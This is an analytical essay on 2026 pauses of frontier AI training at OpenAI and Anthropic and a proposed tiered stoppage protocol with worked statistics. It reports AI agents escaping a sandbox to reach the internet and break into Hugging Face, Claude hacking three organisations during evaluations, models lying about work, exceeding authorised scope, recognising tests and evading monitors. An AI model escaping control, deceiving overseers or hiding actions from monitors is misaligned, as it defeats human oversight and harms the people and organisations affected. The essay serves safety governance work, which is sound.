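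OpenAI restarted RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It never resumed training the model involved in the incident, even though the grader had correctly penalised the behaviour. Instead, it planned a new run with extra alignment work.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's summary of its evidence, which was that testing had found no route to the internet that was both easy for agents to use and invisible to the monitors. That could be true even if there were a difficult route, or an easy one that set off an alert. The claim is reassuring only if somebody stops the run soon after an alert, which did not happen in September.

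News reports disagree about the date of the incident. A syndicated story, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, gives 2 September, which would make the pause 29 days long. Business Standard's account of OpenAI's incident report gives 20 September, and only that date fits the company's own count of 11 days before 1 October. OpenAI evidently counted from when it stopped the affected run. It decided on the wider pause "subsequently", so the wider pause may have been shorter.

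### Did the repairs work?

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in were insufficient. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI ended the hold on its largest training run. The conditions for ending that summer hold had included tighter network controls, and OpenAI had judged that enough of its systems met them.

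The monitoring, however, had improved. When OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident, its new monitors alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as September's would have come more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* appeared on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, so the wider public could not question its evidence beforehand. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security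 overhaul* (2026).

METR and Redwood found these weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, so their statement doesn't cover the repairs made during the September pause. But the published evidence for those repairs also came from OpenAI.

One restriction has outlasted the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models using stored web pages instead of live internet access, and will continue to do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't described those improvements. OpenAI says that training doesn't need the live internet, so it has little reason to hurry. A partial pause that disrupts work this little can reasonably last a long time on modest evidence.

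In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that cuts a research job off from its model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that every job loses its access if Control Room itself fails. The system should prevent a run from continuing after someone has ordered it to end, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order, so staff could still hesitate for two hours before giving it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alerts.

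### A shelved release

On 28 September, while training was still paused, news emerged that OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI gave Astra as an example of how it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

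Pausing a release is easier to sustain than pausing training, because engineers can keep studying and retraining the model while customers use its predecessor. The evidence also suited the decision, since it came from tests of the finished model's behaviour and the decision was whether to let more people rely on that behaviour.

### Anthropic's summer halts and winter delay

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it announced on 30 July. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the set of tasks, tools and grading rules with which a model trains.

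Halting the cyber evaluations stopped the kind of activity in which the harm had occurred. But a developer also uses such evaluations to find out whether its models are dangerous, so a long halt would leave it knowing less about the dangers of its next model. Such a halt needs an early review even if nobody is losing money.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. No warning preceded the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training these models and needed time to meet them. It is reassigning more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft,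 and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

This is closer to a hold point than a provisional stoppage, but it has a review date, which OpenAI's pauses apparently lacked. Amodei has also said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He hasn't given a measure of progress that an outsider could check, and a count of 18,000 repairs doesn't show how many serious flaws remain.

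Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. The announcement came with a long policy essay, and one day's trading may have had other causes, so the rise is only weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any developer that slows down.

### What the written policies require

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, while twenty had agreed to produce one. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give much more detail on what should trigger a pause than on how long it may last.

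Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a Critical model, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company can reopen an assessment if new data appear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, but this reassessment is optional and has no scheduled date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August.

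The safety-case guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September add more specific triggers. They recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further work. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, so its good results would be weaker evidence. The guidelines also recommend an alert system that calls someone and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training. They would not have applied when OpenAI withdrew the long-horizon model from its staff.

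OpenAI's staged reviews of November fill some of that gap because they also cover internal use and release. The Safety Advisory Group, the senior panel, "may" examine these decisions but apparently doesn't have to, so people close to the project could end up doing most of the review.

Anthropic loosened its written commitment to pause in the same year that it began pausing. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports every three to six months. These reports review the evidence regularly, but they assess the company's risks in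 general and wouldn't require a decision about a particular pause.

Making the end of a pause depend on how close rivals are can be rational. In the break-even formula, a close rival increases the loss from each day of pausing and reduces the share of harm that the pause averts. It is still an odd test, because a developer can lose its lead while the hazard stays the same.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. The alert threshold is the first threshold, used for preparing a response. A model that reaches a critical level can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts its safety case.

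None of these documents appears to require stronger evidence to extend a pause than to start one, or to set a date by which someone must review it. Their tests for ending a pause mostly come down to whether the company judges its own safeguards adequate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no higher bar for extending a pause because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume. Work that has reached a critical threshold stays stopped until someone makes the case for proceeding. An FDA clinical hold works the same way, but the FDA must answer a sponsor's complete response within 30 days, and these policies don't give a team with a stopped project a similar right to an answer.

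### Room to change course

OpenAI argues for flexibility mainly because it believes no fixed set of tests written in advance can cover every problem. It reached this conclusion after its long-horizon model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed. It also doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

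Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing should give a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard instead of imposing a fixed delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. What happened in September supports her argument, because OpenAI's agents might not have had time to find the other flaws if the company had promised to restart after three days.

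Competition is the other reason. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When it introduced that clause in 2025, it promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Amodei, who considers a general pause infeasible, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but he hasn't said what evidence would change his mind.

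The argument about unknown failures is a good reason to wait to write an exit test until engineers understand what went wrong, but not to omit the deadline for writing it or the name of the person who will apply it. A developer can settle both on the first night without knowing anything about the fault. Toner's objection doesn't apply to a review deadline either, since reviewers can keep the work stopped if they find the standard unmet.

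Critics object more to who does the judging. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that the public had "no idea" whether the safeguards were good enough. METR and Redwood left readers in much the same position when they reported unverified fixes in October.

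Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine. He told Axios that its duration and robustness would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. The Next Web relayed an Axios report that several senior safety staff had left OpenAI. If a company's internal reviewers are the main check on its restarts, losing experienced ones weakens that check, even if the written policy stays the same.

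OpenAI accepts the need for common rules. In its *AI policy window*, Lehane promises to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Until such rules exist, the company that pauses work also decides whether it can restart, as happened in the 2026 pauses.

| Stop | Evidence at the start | Scope | Stated deadline | What ended it | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
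| OpenAI, long-horizon model, before July | Misbehaviour seen in internal use | Staff access to one model | None | Better results in replayed cases | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in, from July | Confirmed break-in | Research runs using code or tools that might reach the internet | None | Each job met new security controls | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, RL pause, two weeks in summer | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | RL on its latest models intended for release | None announced beforehand | Hardened systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
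| OpenAI, largest RL run, until 28 August | The same | One planned run | None | OpenAI sought evidence from smaller runs but named no pass mark | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Critical hacking ability not ruled out | Astra work below the new security standard | None | Each activity had to meet the controls | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Confirmed contact with an outside chatbot | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | None, but two restart conditions | Gap closed, red-teaming done, further flaws repaired | OpenAI |
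| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, from September | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Public release | None reported | Still held back in OpenAI's November account | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Three break-ins found in past evaluations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | None reported | No test reported; the RL pause lasted several weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, next model, November to January | No incident; higher standards | Pretraining | January, extendable | Due to end when Anthropic is satisfied with its safety progress | Anthropic |

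## A tiered stoppage worked through for one training run

None of the 2026 pauses combined a deadline with a stated standard of evidence for extending the pause beyond it. A hypothetical protocol applied to a hypothetical warning can show how the two would work together and where they might fail.

### What earlier proposals left open

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for all the leading AI developers. It has five steps:

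1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

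The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, one auditor who tests all the developers' models, or the law. Alaga and Schuett found the single auditor particularly promising and thought the law should eventually require such pauses.

They didn't specify what counts as a failure or how long a pause should last. They wanted a very high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid missing dangerous models. They left that conflict unresolved, along with any "tiers for evaluation results". Tiers would ease the conflict, since stopping one run for a day is much less intrusive than halting similar work at every company. They did suggest requiring more demanding and more varied tests to restart than to stop.

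Newer proposals fill some of these gaps. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes a pause on improving frontier models until the government has rules that would let training resume. A more ambitious option sets a numerical threshold but no time limit. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit such as 1% existential risk per month.

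Another plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate models before release and by a set deadline. The center couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Company policies can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise to "pause development when necessary" because it doesn't specify the trigger or the process.

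### Four tiers

Suppose a company adopts the rules below for its RL runs. The figures are illustrative. Only the reviewer at each tier can order a stop at the next tier, so nobody extends a stop they ordered themselves.

| | Hours | Days | Weeks | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stop | 24 hours | 10 more days | 30 more days, renewable once on new evidence | No limit, but a review every 90 days |
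| Evidence needed | Reason to suspect a listed hazard | Someone has ruled out a grading error, and a test that could settle the matter is ready | Clear and convincing new evidence that the hazard is real | A confirmed hazard and a failed repair |
| What stops | The flagged run | The run and staff use of its checkpoints | The same, plus runs that share the suspected cause | The model and anything trained from it |
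| Who orders it | Engineer on call | Duty safety lead | Panel of three, none from the project and one from outside the company | The board's safety committee |
| Who reviews it | Duty safety lead | The panel | The board's safety committee | An outside body |
| Expiry default | Restart, after one 12-hour extension if nobody has looked | No decision: two more days, then a named substitute decides. Inconclusive: partial restart | The same as for days | Work stays stopped |
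| Exit test | A harmless explanation | The planned test finds no clear increase | The cause repaired, then no case in 3,000 fresh episodes | The outside body accepts a safety case |

If the hazard is a higher rate of some bad behaviour, the company counts the evidence as clear and convincing when fresh tests show at least double the previous model's rate, with a p-value below 1%. The p-value is the probability that a gap at least that large would arise by chance if the models were really alike. It isn't the probability that the hazard is imaginary, so the panel still has to use its judgment.

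This example keeps the earlier cost of $5 million a day and assumes that one real increase in twenty would lead to the $10 billion harm. Extending the pause by thirty days then breaks even if reviewers are 60% sure that the increase is real, which is a little below the judges' 73% for clear and convincing evidence.

On the same figures, stopping for 180 more days would not be worthwhile even if reviewers were certain. An open-ended stop is therefore justified only if the hazard is worse or stopping costs less. Alaga and Schuett recommend planning in advance which other projects would use the idle computers. If that cut the daily cost to $500,000, another 180 days would break even at 36% certainty.

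The open-ended tier has review dates but no restart date, because nobody can promise how quickly a repair will work. Gan analyses the same problem for a regulator that wants to limit both risk and delay. In the 18-month scenario, safety research must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the laboratory does nothing else. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet the risk limit with only a year's delay. The regulator must then relax either the risk limit or the delay limit, and the open-ended tier relaxes the delay limit.

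### Three deceptions in 200 episodes

The company tests each week's checkpoint on 200 simulated office tasks, called episodes, in which the model could lie about its work. This week, the model claims in three episodes to have run checks it never ran. Its predecessor, which customers already use, never did this in its 200 episodes.

OpenAI faced a similar warning with GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to do more RL on the same base model.

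Three cases of lying from the new model and none from the other is weak evidence that the new one lies more. If the two models were equally prone to lying, each case would be about equally likely to come from either, and all three would come from the new one about one time in eight (p = 0.12). The company may also run many such comparisons. If it ran 40 on a harmless checkpoint, up to five on average would look at least this bad by chance.

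This evidence is still enough to stop the run for a day, because "the model lied about its work" is on the company's list of hazards and the engineer can point to specific episodes. Within that day, the duty safety lead reads all three transcripts and confirms that the grader was right about the lies. She orders 2,000 new episodes for each model and moves the stop to the days tier. Staff lose access to the checkpoint while the tests run.

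The original three cases don't count towards the second threshold. They prompted the company to look more closely, so adding them to the new results would bias the results towards finding a problem.

### A clear result and a repair

Suppose the new checkpoint lies in 24 of 2,000 episodes and its predecessor lied in five of 2,000. The rates are 1.2% and 0.25%, and the p-value is about 0.0003, so the panel extends the stop for 30 days. The size of the increase is much less certain than the increase itself, since the new rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 16 times the old one.

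The engineers find that an automated grader gave high scores to reports of finished work without checking the work. They correct the grader, go back to a checkpoint from before the problem appeared, and retrain. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI agents to look for such flawed training tasks and removing parts of the training to see whether a bad behaviour disappears.

The repaired model then tells no lies in 3,000 fresh episodes. If its true rate of lying were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Over 100,000 sessions a month, that still allows up to about 100 lies.

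An exit test that permits no cases also often fails models that are under the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail it 78% of the time. Testing 10,000 episodes and permitting up to four cases gives roughly the same assurance, and the same model would fail only 56% of the time. But the larger test takes more than three times as long, and the run stays stopped until it finishes.

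### Models that recognise tests

The 0.1% limit applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in tests. Models are getting better at distinguishing the two. In a 2025 experiment, researchers including members of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score implied that, given one transcript of each kind, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

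A repair can make this worse. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and experiments suggested that noticing a test made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

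Suppose the repaired model recognises 80% of the 3,000 episodes as tests and never lies in those. Only the other 600 provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, and finding no lies in 600 episodes rules out only rates above about 0.5%. That is twice the predecessor's rate of 0.25%, so the clean result wouldn't establish that the repair had worked.

In 2025, Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly by suppressing the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. The company in the example could repeat part of its exit test with such signals suppressed. This is a useful check, but suppressing a signal may change other behaviour, and the model may still recognise tests by other means.

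*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that work should stop before anyone trains systems with dangerous capabilities, without waiting for warnings, because nobody can reliably predict when those capabilities will appear. This is a serious objection to using tiers for hazards that tests can't reveal, and hold points fit those hazards better. Tiers are better suited to a deception that already shows up in ordinary tests.

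### Eight against five

Now suppose the new checkpoint lies eight times in the larger test (0.4%) and its predecessor five times (0.25%). The p-value is about 0.29, so the evidence is far too weak to prolong the stop. The data are consistent with anything from a slight drop in the lying rate to more than a tripling.

The first warning suggested a rate of 1.5%, but eight cases in 2,000 make a true rate above 0.8% unlikely. A doubling from 0.25% to 0.5% is still quite possible. Eight cases are only 1.7 times as likely with a doubling as without one, so they hardly help the panel decide whether the rate has doubled.

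The result also depends on whether both models recognise tests equally often. If the new checkpoint recognised half of its episodes as tests and did not lie in any of them, its eight lies all came from the other 1,000 episodes, a rate of 0.8%. The p-value would fall to about 0.03, which would still miss the second bar, but the panel would have a good reason to measure test recognition before drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

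The company would need roughly 8,000 episodes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, even at the ordinary 5% level. If each episode takes four hours and 200 can run at once, the original 4,000 take a little over three days, but the larger set would take more than 13, which is longer than the ten-day stop.

Some tests take even longer. If the model may misbehave only after working alone for a week, adding computers won't produce a result by Friday. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that a person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that testers of newer OpenAI models sometimes had only days.

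In February 2026, Apollo declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. A deadline can therefore force people to decide before the tests they need exist.

### Four responses to an inconclusive result

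The panel could restart the run in full. This is reasonable if the lies are minor and easy to catch, since another month of holding everything costs $150 million. It is a bad choice if further training would strengthen the habit of lying or staff would start relying on the model's reports. If the rate really is 0.4%, the new checkpoint would tell about 150 more lies per 100,000 sessions than its predecessor. A full restart is also risky when the only reassuring evidence comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

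Holding the run makes sense if a better test is already under way and will finish soon. Without one, the company is paying to wait for evidence that nobody is collecting, which the WTO's rule on provisional measures forbids. Even with a test, the hold may not be worth the money, because the extra episodes would keep the run stopped for about two weeks at a cost of roughly $67 million and could produce another unclear result.

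In a partial restart, training continues inside the sandbox, but staff can't use the new checkpoints for real work. The company tests 2,000 episodes a week, so after four weeks it has tested 8,000 without stopping the run. But the checkpoints change as training continues, so the results can't simply be added together.

The protocol makes a partial restart the default because it limits the damage from either mistake. But the extra safeguards must not depend on the model's honesty. OpenAI describes a model as less monitorable if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning, and a deceptive model might do that. Detectors that inspect the model's internal activity should help more, and OpenAI now runs them on every token the model produces. However, a model may learn to evade those too if the company trains it against them.

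Partial restarts can also become permanent because they inconvenience so few people. This one should therefore lapse after 30 days or a set amount of further training, whichever comes first. Similarly, the sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues covers additional training of up to 10% of the computing used for pretraining, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

A partial restart is the wrong choice if the training run itself is dangerous, for example because the model is good enough at hacking to escape the sandbox. A 30-day limit wouldn't help then. The panel should send that case straight to the board's safety committee.

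The last option is to give the decision to a more independent body and require the developer to prove that the model is safe enough. The outcome can then depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose reviewers initially thought that a doubling and no change were equally likely, and eight cases made them about 63% sure that the rate had doubled. If those who want to stop must make reviewers 73% sure of a doubling, they fail and the run restarts. If the developer must make reviewers 73% sure that nothing has changed, it fails too, because reviewers are only 37% sure of that, and the run stays stopped.

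This suits severe hazards, especially when the company would lose a lot by stopping. It works badly when the outside body is slow, has too few experts, or could not be satisfied by any available test. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to hesitate before giving one auditor so much power, and AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A body with several assessors and a duty to publish its reasons would be harder to misuse but slower.

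A partial restart seems the best of the four options for a result of eight lies against five in an ordinary training run. A second inconclusive result should go to the safety committee, because the panel would by then have had two chances to settle the question and the developer would have the stronger reason to find a better test.

### How people could game the protocol

Someone who wants to keep the run stopped could report one concern as several alerts. Reporting the same lie about unfinished checks in five alerts could lead to five one-day stops, each costing $5 million for the day plus the earlier example's $2 million for stopping and restarting. In a scheme that covers several companies, a leading developer could use false warnings to slow its competitors, and a lagging one could use them to catch up. Alaga and Schuett consider both possibilities, and suggest transparent evaluations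 and whistleblower protection as a check on leading developers.

The company should therefore run one clock per hazard and model, however many alerts arrive. Grouping alerts this way also protects against the opposite trick, in which the project team records 24 lies as 24 unrelated bugs and finds a harmless explanation for each. The duty safety lead should count similar cases together before anyone closes them.

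Timing is easier to manipulate. Under these rules, an inconclusive test leads to a partial restart, so a team that wants to keep training benefits if the test starts late or is too small. A test that repeated the original 200 episodes per model would have less than a 1% chance of meeting the second bar, even if the true rates were 1.2% and 0.25%. With 2,000 episodes per model, the chance is above 80%. The order that starts the days tier should therefore fix the number of episodes and the starting time, and someone outside the project should choose both.

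If the project team delays the tests, the stop should lengthen by the same number of days. If the testers cause the delay, they should get only the two-day extension, because otherwise they could keep the run stopped by working slowly. Testers should also wait for the results of all 2,000 episodes before announcing a finding, unless they set a stricter threshold beforehand for announcing one early. Checking the results every few hours and announcing a finding as soon as the numbers look bad produces false alarms for the same reason that repeated checks do in drug trials.

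An exit test is easiest to pass if it only requires the team to carry out some work. Buhl and colleagues point out that running good tests on a system doesn't establish that it is safe enough. "The model told no lies in 3,000 fresh episodes" is a better condition than "the team has completed its deception tests", because the team could meet the second even if the model lied constantly.

The episodes also need to be fresh. If engineers repair the model using the same 2,000 episodes that exposed the fault, it may learn those tasks without becoming more honest. Someone other than the engineers should write the new episodes and keep them private. Alaga and Schuett also suggest keeping some of the testing method secret and having people interact with the model during long tests. These measures make it harder to train a model to pass the test, but also harder for outsiders to judge the test's quality.

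A company could even gain from the stop. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers might keep improving their methods during a pause and then make a sudden jump when it ends. In the example, the team could spend the 30 days preparing a much larger run and restart with that instead. The exit decision should therefore cover only the original run at its original size, and anything bigger should need a new review.

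Pressure on the reviewers is the hardest problem to solve. AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to find their models safe, and doubts that an institution able to resist this pressure is easy to build. OpenAI's guidelines give each senior reviewer a veto, and 卜 reports that those reviewers include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. At least one of them probably wants the run to succeed as much as the project team does.

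A veto helps only if the run can't restart without the reviewer's consent. In the days tier, the run partly restarts unless the panel finds clear evidence of a hazard, so an executive who wants to resume it only has to create doubt. The panel's outside member should therefore serve a fixed term that the company's managers can't cut short, and the panel should publish its votes and reasons within the company.

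According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines make a senior leader responsible for each run's safety case and count safety in performance reviews. This could encourage leaders to take warnings seriously, but it could also encourage them to record fewer incidents, so the company should judge them partly by how many of its planted faults their teams report.

thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. It could provide the panel's outside member or review open-ended stops. But it would be judging its own founders' runs, so developers would need to fund it in a way that doesn't depend on its decisions.
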